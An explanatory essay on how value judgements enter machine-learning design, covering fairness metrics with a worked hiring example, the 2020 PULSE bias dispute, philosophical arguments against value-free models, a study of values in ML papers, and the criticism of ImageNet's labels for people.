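# Whether building datasets and AI models involves value judgements, and what fairness requires in practice

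## What "value-laden" and "fair" mean

In machine learning, a program works out a rule from examples instead of a programmer writing it by hand. A bank that wants to know which applicants will repay a loan can give such a program the records of past borrowers. The program produces a model, which is a formula that turns a new applicant's details into a prediction. Banks, courts, hospitals, employers and social-media companies use such models to help decide who gets credit, bail, treatment or an interview, and which posts and advertisements people see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* traces much of the academic debate about these systems to 2016, when the news site ProPublica said that a widely used score for predicting reoffending was unfair to Black defendants. A related debate is about how far the people who build these systems make moral and political decisions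 when they make technical ones.

A choice is value-laden when the evidence and the task do not settle it, so whoever makes it relies on a judgement of what matters. A bank makes such a choice when it decides how many reliable borrowers it should turn away to avoid one default, but rarely when it picks a format for storing incomes.

"Fair" is harder to define. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the word has its ordinary meaning when people apply it to algorithms, but people disagree about what that meaning is. Some think fairness is comparative and requires treating like cases alike. Others think a model can also be unfair for reasons that don't involve comparing people, such as being inaccurate or producing results no one can explain. The measures engineers use are mostly comparative, and mostly compare groups such as races or sexes.

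### The steps of development

Suresh and Guttag's *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019, revised 2021) follows an imaginary loan-approval system from the first data to the finished product. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues' *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) catalogues the choices behind real systems in lending and criminal justice. Together, the papers describe at least one debatable choice for every step of building a system.

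Development starts with a purpose. A bank may want the highest profit, while a public lender may want to reach people who have never had credit. The purpose also determines which actions the system can take. If it can only grant or refuse a loan, it will never offer a longer loan at lower interest. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a mathematical test of fairness cannot show whether the available options were acceptable.

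The team then chooses the target variable, the quantity the model will predict. Nobody has a record of "creditworthiness", so the team uses a stand-in (a proxy), such as whether a person repaid an earlier loan.

The team then has to decide whose data to collect. It could choose everyone in the state, earlier applicants, or people with credit cards. Whichever group the team picks, the bank has repayment records only for people it lent to, not for those it refused.

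Each example also needs a label, the answer the model learns to reproduce. Here, someone has to decide what counts as repaying. Some records include only loans from formal banks, and Mitchell and colleagues note that immigrant communities have historically relied more on informal loans. A label based on bank records makes those borrowers look less reliable than they were.

In training, the program adjusts the model to make its errors on the examples as small as it can. The team chooses how to combine those errors, and an average over all borrowers gives a small group little weight. The team also chooses which facts the model may use, and that choice can change which of two applicants ranks higher.

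The trained model produces a score, say between 0 and 1, and the team sets a threshold above which the bank lends. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in the *Classification* chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, show how the threshold follows from the cost of each kind of error. Suppose an applicant will repay with probability *p*. If a default costs the bank *L*, the expected cost of lending is (1 − *p*) × *L*. If losing a good customer costs *G*, the expected cost of refusing is *p* × *G*. Lending has the lower expected cost when *p* is above *L* / (*L* + *G*). If both errors cost the same, the threshold is 0.5; if a default costs four times as much as a lost customer, it is 0.8. These calculations cover only the bank's costs. Refusing someone a loan for a degree does a different kind of harm from refusing a loan for a holiday home, and the formula accounts for that harm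 only if somebody adds it.

Last, when the bank deploys the system, someone decides what the loan officer sees on the screen and whether a refused applicant can challenge the result.

Many other decisions involve much less value judgement. Engineers can choose between two training methods just by measuring which produces fewer errors on examples kept out of training, provided someone has already decided what counts as an error and how much each one matters.

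### The PULSE dispute

In June 2020, two well-known AI researchers argued on Twitter about where in this sequence the problem arises. The argument began over PULSE, a Duke University tool that turns a blurred photograph of a face into a sharp one.

*PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that can turn a blurred image of a face as small as 16 by 16 pixels into a sharp one of 1,024 by 1,024. Nearly all the added detail has to come from somewhere other than the input, and the tool gets it from StyleGAN, an image generator built by the chip company NVIDIA. It searches the faces StyleGAN can produce until it finds one that matches the blurred input when shrunk. Very many different faces would match, so the tool makes up a person who could have produced the blur and cannot recover the real one.

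On 19 June a programmer posted a version that anyone could run. The next day a user gave it a blurred photo of Barack Obama and got back a picture of a white man. The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020) reported similar results for the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased." StyleGAN had learned from Flickr photographs, most of them of white people, and LeCun wrote that if the same system were trained on pictures from Senegal, everyone would look African. Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* (2020) quotes the reply from Timnit Gebru, then technical co-lead of Google's ethical AI team: "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." VentureBeat's *A deep learning pioneer's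 teachable moment on AI bias* (2020) quotes the main message of a conference tutorial Gebru had just given, that fairness "is not just about data sets, and it's not just about math", but also about society.

LeCun then clarified his position in a thread of 17 posts, much of which Kurenkov (2020) reproduces in The Gradient's *Lessons from the PULSE Model and Discussion*. LeCun had not written that systems are biased *only* when data is biased, and he now listed five causes of bias: the data, the features (the facts a model takes in), the model's architecture, the objective it optimises, and the way people deploy it. But he still thought that the bias in PULSE came from the data, and that data is the main source of bias in modern systems generally, because they learn their own features from raw input, which leaves designers fewer places to introduce bias.

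The Duke team's own tests mostly support LeCun on the narrow question of what made the faces white. Using a more balanced set of photographs, the researchers found a matching face for 79.2% of Black subjects, 83.4% of white subjects and 90.2% of Latino subjects, differences too small to explain the results. Widening the search and starting it from many random points did not seem to help either. They concluded that StyleGAN produces white faces far more often, and cited an earlier analysis in which 72.6% of its faces were white and 10.1% Black. However, the artist Mario Klingemann told The Verge that a different search method gave more varied faces for the same Obama picture with the same generator. Klingemann showed only a handful of images and the Duke team gave no figures for its random starts, so it remains unclear how much the search contributed.

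The training data does not explain everything that went wrong, however. The Duke researchers had tested PULSE on a standard collection of celebrity photographs that is almost 90% white. They wrote that they chose it as a basic proof of concept. It was also the accepted benchmark in their field, and they later acknowledged that for this reason "issues of bias in this field may go unnoticed". Retraining StyleGAN on other photographs would not have changed their choice of test photographs.

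Suresh and Guttag also write that LeCun's first post was not necessarily false, but that it treated the data as a finished object, cut off from the people and habits that produced it. LeCun's proposed remedy, to equalise how often each category of person appears in training, has the same problem, because someone has to choose the categories. He and Gebru were also, to some extent, answering different questions, since his claim was about the cause of an error and hers was about harms. Training on photographs from Senegal would not answer objections to who builds these tools and what they are for.

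They also disagreed about who was responsible. LeCun thought the duty of care fell "not so much" on researchers as on the engineers who build products, since bias does more damage in a product than in an academic paper. David Ha, a researcher at Google, objected that as long as the field measures progress on biased data, its methods will absorb the bias, and telling engineers to retrain on better data won't help much. Deborah Raji, who studies accountability in AI, told The Verge that the head of an industrial laboratory should understand how much research sets the norms for engineering. LeCun replied that he had never denied it. Some of the commenters Kurenkov quotes sided with LeCun, arguing that researchers need the familiar datasets to compare their results with earlier ones, that new data is expensive, and that clearly stating the limits should be enough.

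PULSE only partly fits either account. It was not used to make decisions about anyone, and the Duke team described the face version as purely an art project, which supports LeCun's sense of proportion. But the research code went straight to the public, so there was no product engineer to pass the duty on to. Ha's argument seems the stronger reason to give researchers a share of the responsibility, because an engineer who adopts a method tested almost entirely on white faces cannot tell from the published results how well it works on others.

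### Three senses of "bias"

Part of the disagreement came from the word "bias". Birhane (2026), in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry *Algorithmic Bias*, observes that people use the term as shorthand for problems at every step from framing the task to deployment. It helps to separate statistical bias, unequal performance and unjust outcomes.

Statistical bias is a systematic mismatch between the data and the world as it is. The sample may leave people out, or the measurements may be inaccurate. In their chapter *Datasets*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe an early example, TIMIT, a collection of recordings that speech-recognition researchers began using in the late 1980s. Of its 630 speakers, 578 were white and 70% were men, and most worked for Texas Instruments.

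Unequal performance means a system makes more mistakes about one group than another. Statistical bias can cause it, but so can a perfectly representative sample. The Verge gives the example of a face dataset that matches the UK population. Most of the faces would be white, so a system trained on it would do worse on everyone else. "Unbiased data" can therefore mean data that mirrors the population, or data with enough examples of each group for the system to work equally well on all of them, and a team has to decide which it wants.

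An outcome can be unjust even when the data is accurate and the system reproduces it faithfully. Suresh and Guttag (2019) give image search as an example in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, the first version of their paper. In 2018, women led 5% of the 500 largest American companies, but Google decided to show women in more than 5% of its image results for "CEO". Someone who thinks a search engine should mirror the world will disagree with that decision, and a more accurate count of chief executives would not settle the disagreement.

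The distinction matters because the remedies differ. In the revised paper, Suresh and Guttag imagine a researcher whose model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. The researcher adds records of more female patients, and the model improves. A colleague whose model rates women's job applications too low tries the same thing, but it doesn't work. The labels in that case are ratings by human assessors who marked women down, so adding more of them trains the model on the same bias.

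### The fairness measures

Unequal performance sounds like something one could simply measure. An invented example shows why a number by itself does not settle the matter.

A tool screens 100 job applicants from group A and 100 from group B. The base rate, meaning the share of applicants who are qualified, is 60% in group A and 30% in group B. The tool selects 60 applicants from A, of whom 48 are qualified, and 30 from B, of whom 24 are qualified.

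| Measure | What must be equal across groups | Group A | Group B | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of all applicants selected | 60 of 100 (60%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | No |
| Equal opportunity | Share of the qualified selected | 48 of 60 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) | Yes |
| Equal false positive rates | Share of the unqualified selected | 12 of 40 (30%) | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | No |
| Predictive parity | Share of the selected who are qualified | 48 of 60 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) | Yes |
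| Equal accuracy | Share of all decisions that are right | 76 of 100 (76%) | 88 of 100 (88%) | No |

Equal opportunity is the same requirement as equal false negative rates, because a tool that selects 80% of qualified people misses the other 20%. This tool does not satisfy what the technical literature calls equalised odds, which also requires equal false positive rates.

Accuracy looks good for group B mostly because the group's base rate is low. A tool that rejected all of the group's 100 members would still be right 70 times. A similar effect appears in a well-known set of American census records from 1994, used to predict who earns more than $50,000. In *Datasets*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan report that a standard model is right about 85% of the time overall, 91% for Black people and nearly 93% for women. Almost everyone in those two groups earned less than the cut-off, so guessing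 "less" was usually right.

Demographic parity does not depend on who is qualified. To meet it with the same 90 places, the tool would have to select 45 people from each group. Even a tool that never made a mistake would select 15 unqualified people from B and turn away 15 qualified people from A. That looks perverse if the label "qualified" is sound, but more reasonable if the label comes from prejudiced ratings or if group B never had a decent chance to qualify. Mitchell and colleagues give both as reasons why someone might want the measure. Demographic parity is also the measure closest to disparate impact, the legal term for a rule that treats everyone alike on its face but burdens a protected group more.

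Calibration requires a given score to correspond to the same actual frequency in each group. Suppose the tool gives everyone it selects a score of 0.80 and everyone it rejects 0.16. Across all 200 applicants, both scores match the share of people who are qualified, and 0.80 also matches within each group. But among people who score 0.16, 30% of those in group A and 8.6% of those in group B are qualified. The tool is therefore not calibrated, although it satisfies predictive parity, which concerns only the people selected.

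Another idea is to hide group membership from the model, but the *Classification* chapter explains why this often fails. Many harmless-looking facts correlate slightly with sex or race, as visits to Pinterest once did with being female, and a model given enough of them can in effect infer the group membership that engineers removed.

Each measure also favours someone's interests. Mitchell and colleagues associate equal error rates with the people being judged, because a qualified applicant wants the same chance as any other qualified applicant. Predictive parity suits the decision-maker, who knows only whom the tool picked and wants those people to be equally likely to be qualified in either group. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues that most definitions of fairness encode the decision-maker's interests, such as profit, and that researchers should study how automated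 decisions affect people's welfare.

The consequences of a decision also matter. A false positive in hiring gives an unqualified person a job, but a false positive in deciding whom to detain locks up someone who would not have reoffended. Group A would then have reason to object to the gap between 30% and 8.6%. An imperfect tool cannot satisfy every measure when base rates differ, as the dispute over the reoffending score made widely known, so a developer has to choose. The maxim that like cases deserve like treatment does not settle the choice, because it supports equal opportunity if "like" means equally qualified and calibration if it means having the same score.

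## The argument that no model is free of values

A developer who chooses between fairness measures is making a value judgement, and the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson (2024) argues in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* that no model built for real use can be free of values. By contrast, 40% of respondents in a 2018 Pew Research Center survey thought that computer programs could make decisions free of human bias. Johnson's argument does not depend on unjust data or commercial pressure on engineers. In Johnson's view, even a superhuman engineer with no worldly interests could not build a value-free model for real use.

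Johnson is arguing against the value-free ideal, the view that moral and political values should play no part in deciding what the evidence supports. People who defend the ideal accept that values affect which problems scientists work on and who pays for the work. They want to keep values out of the step from evidence to conclusion. Johnson takes arguments that philosophers had already made about that step in science and applies them to machine learning:

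1. *Underdetermination.* Any finite set of data fits many different models, so developers need assumptions that the data do not supply.
2. *Inductive risk.* Any model can be wrong, and deciding whether it is reliable enough to use means weighing how bad its errors would be.
3. *Demarcation.* Developers cannot escape moral and political values by relying only on scientific virtues such as simplicity, because no clean line separates the two.
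4. *Conclusion.* No model that people use to make decisions about the world can be free of moral and political values.

The inductive risk argument would be enough by itself to show that no model is free of values. The underdetermination argument would show this only in combination with the demarcation argument, because assumptions are not necessarily moral ones.

### Underdetermination

Suppose a bank describes each applicant by ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the person owns a home. That allows for 2¹⁰, or 1,024, kinds of applicant. Suppose the bank has records for 1,000 of these kinds, and that people of the same kind always behaved the same way. A model can fit every record and still predict anything about the other 24 kinds. There are 2²⁴ such models, about 16.8 million, and the records give no reason to prefer one over another. Real applicants differ in far more than ten ways,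 and even complete records would not prove that next year's borrowers will behave like last year's. Johnson traces this last difficulty to David Hume, who asked in the eighteenth century what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past.

Computer scientists have proved related results, known as no-free-lunch theorems. Tom Sterkenburg explains in *Values in Machine Learning* (2025) that every learning method will very probably produce a bad model in some possible situations. A method's success therefore depends on whether its built-in assumptions suit the situation.

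That makes the first premise secure. In 2021 the philosopher Ravit Dotan tried to argue directly from this premise to moral values. Without assumptions, Dotan argued, all models have the same expected accuracy, so the reason for preferring one must be something other than accuracy, and moral and social values are natural candidates. Sterkenburg replies that the equal-accuracy result holds only if every possible pattern is equally likely. In the bank's case, each of the 16.8 million models would then, on average, predict 12 of the 24 unknown kinds correctly. But anyone who thinks all those patterns are equally likely has already assumed that past borrowers reveal nothing about new ones.

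Sterkenburg's main objection is that the missing assumption can be a belief about facts. A chemist who believes that each crystalline substance has one characteristic form can infer the crystal form of a salt from a single sample. Sterkenburg's machine-learning example is a system that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits in American postcodes. The team assumed that a feature detector useful in one part of an image would be useful in the other parts, and that moving a digit slightly does not turn it into another digit. They built both assumptions into the network so that it would do better on digits outside its training data.

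This objection works against anyone who tries to derive moral values from underdetermination alone. However, facts about handwriting did not determine every choice in LeCun's system. The team measured error by the squared differences between the network's outputs and the right answers, rather than by the more obvious count of misread digits, because the training method needed a measure that changes smoothly. Convenience also played a part in how they set the network's starting weights. Sterkenburg leaves open whether convenience counts as a value in Johnson's sense. A choice made for convenience would matter morally if it affected somebody, for example by making one group's handwriting harder for the system to read, but nothing in this case suggests that it did.

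### Inductive risk

Richard Rudner gave the argument from inductive risk its classic form in 1953. Scientists can never completely verify a hypothesis, so to accept one they must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on "how serious a mistake would be". In Johnson's version of Rudner's example, engineers who make buckles for seat belts should demand much better evidence that their design works than engineers who make buckles for trouser belts.

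The formula for the bank's lending threshold quantifies this. If shipping a faulty batch of seat belts does 999 times as much harm as scrapping a good one, the company should be more than 99.9% sure that a batch is sound before shipping it. The company can test buckles to estimate how likely a batch is to be sound, but those tests can't determine how much worse one harm is than the other.

Heather Douglas revived the argument in 2000. In later work she added that scientists must consider the effects of being wrong because other people treat what they say as authoritative. Johnson thinks this applies at least as strongly to software, which can affect many more people than any one scientist can. A program that detects human shapes may be good enough at 70% accuracy if it switches on office lights, but a self-driving car needs one that is almost perfect.

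The costs of errors can also determine which of two models counts as better. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, discusses a common score called the F-beta measure, which combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) with recall (the share of real cases that the model flags). The formula is

F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall),

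where whoever evaluates the model chooses β. Suppose one tumour detector has 90% precision and 60% recall, and another has 60% precision and 90% recall. With β = 1, both score 0.72. With β = 2, which gives missed tumours more weight, the first scores 0.64 and the second 0.82. With β = 0.5 the scores swap. A team that says it simply picked the best-performing detector has already decided how bad a missed tumour is compared with a false alarm.

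The best-known reply goes back to Richard Jeffrey in 1956. According to this reply, scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses because they can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do. Sterkenburg notes that Jeffrey himself was less confident, and wrote that the view faced "great difficulties". Still, many people find the view natural for software. The guide to COMPAS, a score for predicting reoffending, treats the score as an assessment for officials to interpret. One official could use the same probability to decide about bail and another to decide who gets support, and errors would have different consequences in each case.

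Rudner had anticipated the reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.7 accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 0.7, which could also be wrong. Jeffrey's defenders answer that having a degree of confidence is not an act of accepting anything. Critics respond that real scientists don't have exact probabilities in mind and must make decisions to produce them. Johnson allows that a computer might come closer to the ideal, but points out that most systems in use also classify people or things. A self-driving car, for example, can't just report a 4% chance of a pedestrian and let its passenger decide what to do. Johnson also cites evidence that risk scores influence judges, so a developer who supplies only a number still affects the ruling.

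Even where users do make the decision, someone has to choose which probability to give them. The hypothetical hiring tool in the previous section gave everyone it rejected the same score, although those from group A were more likely to be qualified. Reporting a separate probability for each group would be more accurate, but it would mean treating people differently according to their group. The developer cannot decide whether that is acceptable from statistics alone.

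Jeffrey's reply therefore works only for the choice of threshold, and only if users understand the probability and are free to act on it. A weather forecast is a good example, because a farmer and a family planning a picnic can respond differently to the same 30% chance of rain.

Gregor Betz defended the value-free ideal in 2013 with a more general version of this strategy. He argued that scientists should hedge their claims until they are beyond reasonable doubt, for instance by giving a range instead of a single figure, or by saying what follows under each of several assumptions. This works well for a report to a government, whose readers can compare the options. It is harder for a developer, because ten design choices with three reasonable options each would produce 59,049 different models, too many to build and explain. The developer also has to put one of them into use eventually. Following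 Betz's advice can keep a developer's values out of what it says about a model, but it still has to choose one threshold and one definition of error for the model.

### Demarcation

Defenders of the value-free ideal accept that scientists need standards that the data do not supply. They often start from a list that Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, published in 1977: accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Philosophers call these *epistemic* values because they are supposed to help people find out what is true. Scientists who use only these values would seem to keep morality and politics out of their work.

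In the 1990s Helen Longino challenged this by comparing Kuhn's list with one drawn from feminist work on science. Her list includes novelty and "ontological heterogeneity", a preference for theories that recognise many different kinds of things. Kuhn's virtue of consistency favours theories that agree with those already accepted. If the accepted theories overlook women, consistency helps to keep it that way, and a scientist who wants to change that has a reason to prefer novelty. So in Longino's view the choice between the lists is partly political, even for someone who chooses Kuhn's.

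Johnson develops this in two ways. First, a developer who picks a simple model over a more flexible one has to say why simplicity matters in this case, and the answer will probably refer to what the model is for and who will use it. Second, simplicity takes on the values of the society in which people apply it. Johnson's example is the sleeping drug Ambien, which American regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. About twenty years later, researchers found that women had been getting nearly twice as much as they should, and that many still had enough of the drug in their bodies the next morning to impair their driving. According to Johnson, the earlier researchers had kept things simple by treating men's bodies as the standard case.

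The Ambien example seems weaker than Johnson suggests. The recommended dose was wrong for women, so accuracy, the first virtue on Kuhn's list, was already a reason to study the sexes separately. Politics may well explain why researchers thought this simplification was harmless and why it took so long to correct. But a purely scientific standard could still have been available all along.

Sterkenburg also argues that a preference for simplicity sometimes has a non-political justification. A basic learning rule picks, from a set of possible models, the one that makes the fewest errors on the training examples. If the set is not too complex, and the examples are independent draws from the same population as future cases, then with enough examples the chosen model will very probably do almost as well as the best one in the set. In a standard version of this theorem, 2 ln(2*N*/*δ*)/*ε*² examples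 are enough for a set of *N* models to come within *ε* of the best error rate with probability 1 − *δ*. With both *ε* and *δ* at 0.05, about 8,500 examples are enough for a thousand models and about 14,000 for a million. A developer with 9,000 examples therefore has a non-political reason to prefer the smaller set.

The theorem doesn't determine which thousand models to consider or how to count errors, and theorists assume independent draws partly because that makes the mathematics easier. Very large modern networks also often do well on new cases despite being far more complex than is advisable under the classical theory, so developers have to decide how far to follow it.

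Johnson also argues that every justification has to stop somewhere, and that stopping is a practical decision. Sterkenburg replies that if Hume was right and nothing ultimately justifies learning from experience, moral values can't justify it either, so running out of scientific reasons doesn't make the last one a moral reason.

Part of this dispute is about what it means for a choice to involve values, since values can motivate a choice without being needed to justify it. Sterkenburg borrows an example from the philosopher Zina Ward, in which a politician votes for better health benefits for the elderly because he owns a nursing-home company. The vote might still be justified because elderly people need the care. Similarly, a company might choose a simple model because it is cheap, while the small size of its dataset makes that the right choice scientifically.

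Longino and Johnson argue persuasively that a virtue such as consistency or simplicity can carry political assumptions without anyone noticing, but they have not shown that it always does. Two kinds of reason can be different even if they are sometimes hard to separate, and Sterkenburg's digit reader has fairly clear examples of both.

### How much the argument establishes

Sterkenburg agrees that judgements other than scientific ones inevitably enter the design of real systems, so he is not defending value-free machine learning. He also sets aside inductive risk, which he notes philosophers generally regard as the strongest argument of this kind. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* goes further and calls the value-free ideal "dead and buried" in machine learning, although philosophers of science still argue about it.

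These writers agree on a modest claim, that some of the choices behind any model that people put to use rest on judgements about what matters. In 2022 work that Sterkenburg summarises, Justin Biddle identified six stages at which developers' judgements reflect values. Biddle studied systems that predict reoffending, but the stages also apply to a bank's models.

| Biddle's stage | A judgement the bank might face |
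|---|---|
| Identifying and framing the problem | Whether to look for safe borrowers or for people a loan would help |
| Data, and what the model should be able to do | How many gaps to accept in records from poor districts in order to include them |
| Accuracy and explainability | How much accuracy to give up for a model that staff can explain |
| Conceptions of fairness | Whether to equalise approval rates or error rates |
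| Choice of outputs | Whether loan officers see a probability or only "high risk" |
| Transparency at deployment | How much to tell applicants about the model |

Even a team that cares only about technical quality may have to make value judgements about its data. Ratti points out that medical records from an underserved area may be full of gaps, so including them may make a dataset more representative but less complete. Labelling can also require judgement, as when the makers of the photo dataset ImageNet had to decide which words could describe a person.

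Biddle's list does not establish the strong claim that every part of every model is political. Sterkenburg observes that Biddle sometimes uses "algorithm" for the procedure that learns and sometimes for the finished model. A bank could change most of its answers in the table and keep using the same learning procedure. Johnson's wording is often close to the strong claim, since she writes that questions about design belong to ethics "all the way down". But she excludes imaginary algorithms that run on invented data and affect nobody.

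Whether an algorithm does harm can depend on how it is used, even when the algorithm is as simple as alphabetical order. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022) describes two cases. In 2020, schools in the Toronto area used alphabetical order to assign pupils to online classes. The schools were slow to hire enough teachers, and pupils whose names began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for lessons. Alphabetical order also put almost 80 Asian students in one room for an examination Stinson supervised, but this did them no harm because they had the same desks and lighting as everyone else.

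Stinson concludes that an algorithm can itself be biased, if "algorithm" means a set of rules for a particular task. The Toronto records were accurate, and the only way to "fix the data" would have been to change children's names. But the same example counts against the strong claim, because alphabetical order was harmless in the examination hall and became unfair when schools used it to decide who would go without a teacher.

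The weak claim is also more useful to someone reviewing a system than the belief that every line of code is equally political, because it helps the reviewer decide what to examine. The reviewer can look for choices that affect people and that the evidence doesn't settle, and leave the factual questions to measurement. Facebook tried to make this kind of separation for its misinformation detectors.

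### What influential papers value

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) examined which values researchers express in their papers. It covered 100 highly cited papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, drawn from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Six researchers read the abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions, and marked each sentence that presented a property of the work as desirable. They started from a list of ethical principles and user rights and added other values as they found them. They annotated more than 3,500 sentences and identified 59 values.

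Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalisation (doing well on new data or tasks) in 89%, building on past work in 88%, quantitative evidence in 85%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. None of the papers mentioned justice, autonomy or respect for persons. In justifying their projects, 68% of the papers mentioned no need in society, and only 4% rigorously explained how the work would serve one. Two papers mentioned possible harms, and only one of those discussed them.

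In these counts, "value" means any property that people consider desirable in research, so a high count for performance is not evidence of a political commitment. Two annotators working on the same paper agreed on 87% of their decisions about values, but most values are absent from most sentences, so they were likely to agree often by chance. On a measure that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.45, which is usually described as moderate. They agreed more closely about harms and social needs. The sample was also deliberately limited to influential papers, the most recent from 2019. NeurIPS began asking authors to discuss the broader impact of their work in 2020, so the figure for harms may be out of date.

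Birhane and colleagues also argue that the field defines its values in ways that concentrate power. In the papers they studied, researchers measured performance by averaging over all cases with equal weight, which can hide failures on small groups, and never discussed the alternatives. They praised efficiency mostly because it allows bigger models, and hardly ever because it would help people with fewer resources. The share of papers with an author from a large technology company rose from 13% to 47% in ten years. These findings fit Birhane and colleagues' interpretation, but counting what researchers praise cannot show who gained from the research. The evidence more securely shows that researchers made these choices without defending them, though an average over all cases may be the right measure for some tasks.

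### Whose values should count

Even if values are unavoidable, not every value is acceptable. Douglas proposed that values may affect how much evidence someone demands but must not replace evidence, a limit that would apply to developers too. A hospital may tolerate many false alarms from a tumour detector because missing a tumour is worse, but wanting the detector to find more tumours does not justify reporting that it does. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* suggests judging values by whether they produce a system fit for its purpose and its users. This rules out praising a model for accuracy alone, but it does not settle who decides the model's purpose.

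The least demanding answer is to let developers decide and require them to disclose what they decided. They could publish a model card, a short standard document that describes what a model is for and how its makers tested it. Users could then avoid a system whose priorities they reject, or ask for a different threshold. But developers can only disclose what they know, and some of what a model does is nobody's decision. Ratti describes how a network may sort medical images by a non-medical detail in the picture. A statement of the designers' values wouldn't reveal that, although testing might. Knowing about a choice also doesn't give people the power to change it. If every local bank scores a person with the same model, that person gains little from reading the model card.

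Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, want the people affected to share in the decisions. They draw on social choice theory, the mathematical study of combining many people's preferences into one decision. They see uses for it in deciding whether to build a system at all, in choosing its data, labels and training objectives, and in deciding how it should behave in use. For software that filters job applications, people could vote on a small set of measures that the system has to meet, using voting methods designed to represent different groups fairly. They could then set each limit at the median of their proposals. If five groups proposed maximum gaps in selection rates of 2, 4, 5, 8 and 20 percentage points, the median would be 5. It would stay at 5 if the last group exaggerated and proposed 100, while the average would rise from 7.8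 to 23.8.

The theory also supplies tests of whether a procedure gives people real influence. One is that nobody should get a worse result by taking part than by staying away. Another is that a procedure should treat all participants alike, but the paper notes that a system could pass this test by ignoring everybody equally. Equal treatment also isn't always right, because some people have much more at stake than others.

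Bachmann and colleagues present a framework but do not test it on a real system. They say that choosing a measure and its limit together, with guarantees of fairness, is an unsolved problem. Under any voting rule, someone also has to decide who votes and how much each vote counts. The paper proposes settling those questions democratically too, perhaps through a council with expert advisers, but someone would have to choose the council. A majority can also vote for a system that treats a minority badly. Collective decision looks most promising for a few large questions that people can understand in advance, such as whether a city should use a model at all, but it is hard to imagine a vote on technical details such as how to set a network's starting weights.

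Developers will go on making most of the smaller choices, so their professional responsibility matters. Douglas holds that scientists must be neither reckless (knowingly creating an unreasonable risk) nor negligent (failing to notice a risk they should have noticed). Stinson applies the distinction to a 2016 paper by Wu and Zhang, who trained a system to predict "criminality" from photographs of faces. They apparently did not expect the system to cause harm, but Stinson calls the paper negligent because Francis Galton had tried something similar in the nineteenth century and plenty of published work explained what was wrong with the approach.

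Johnson doubts that individual conscience is enough and suggests review boards for algorithms, like those that approve medical research on people. Douglas points out that institutions set up such boards because individual scientists were making bad decisions. A board could examine choices too technical for a public vote, and could stop a project instead of just publishing its faults. Its members would also bring their own values, and Johnson acknowledges a concern that such boards can threaten academic freedom.

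A duty to avoid negligence also depends on what a competent developer ought to know, which changes over time. Stinson thinks the Toronto schools may fall into a grey area, because it is hard to say whether they should have foreseen that alphabetical order would leave mostly Chinese-Canadian children waiting. A school board that did the same today would have less excuse.

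## The ImageNet photo dataset: how people are labelled

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million labelled photographs that researchers use to train and test image-recognition systems. Its makers, who first presented it in 2009, relied mostly on a dictionary for the words used to label people. The resulting labels included insults and many traits that nobody can see in a photograph. The ImageNet team has since removed 94% of the categories for people.

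### From dictionary to dataset

According to *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), the original ImageNet team wanted pictures for every English noun, so it took its categories from WordNet. Psychologists and linguists at Princeton began building this database in 1985. It groups synonyms into concepts and arranges the concepts in a hierarchy, in which a coffee table is a kind of table. For each concept, the team's software collected pictures from several search engines.

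Only about one in ten of the pictures matched its concept, so the team paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check them. Each worker saw a concept, such as "Burmese cat", with its definition and a set of pictures, and clicked on every picture that showed it. A picture went into the dataset if enough workers agreed that it showed the concept.

The full dataset had 21,841 categories, of which 2,832 were for people. Most researchers used a smaller set of 1,000 categories from a yearly contest. A neural network from the University of Toronto won the contest easily in 2012, and many people regard that win as the start of modern AI. The contest set has only three categories for people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

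This procedure works better for Burmese cats than for people. The team asked workers whether a picture showed a philanthropist, but not whether a picture could show that. It required more agreement for categories that were hard to see, but some pictures nearly always got through because there were so many candidates and workers tended to say yes when in doubt. Search engines also return the most distinctive pictures for a word, so the category "Bahamian" consisted mostly of people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions.

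### The criticism

In *Excavating AI* (September 2019), the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen described labels they had found in ImageNet's categories for people. A child in sunglasses was labelled a "failure, loser", a man drinking beer an "alcoholic", and a young woman on a beach towel a "kleptomaniac". They also trained a model on these categories alone and put it online as ImageNet Roulette, where people could upload photos of themselves and see how the model labelled them.

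Crawford and Paglen argue that every level of such a dataset is political. ImageNet's hierarchy placed "hermaphrodite" under "bisexual" and "bisexual" under "sensualist". Its categories also involved judgements, since a category for debtors assumes that debt shows in a person's face. There were even separate categories for assistant and associate professors. At the lowest level, someone attached each label to a picture of a particular person. Crawford and Paglen conclude that deleting offensive words or balancing skin tones won't easily fix the problem, because somebody still decides what pictures of people mean.

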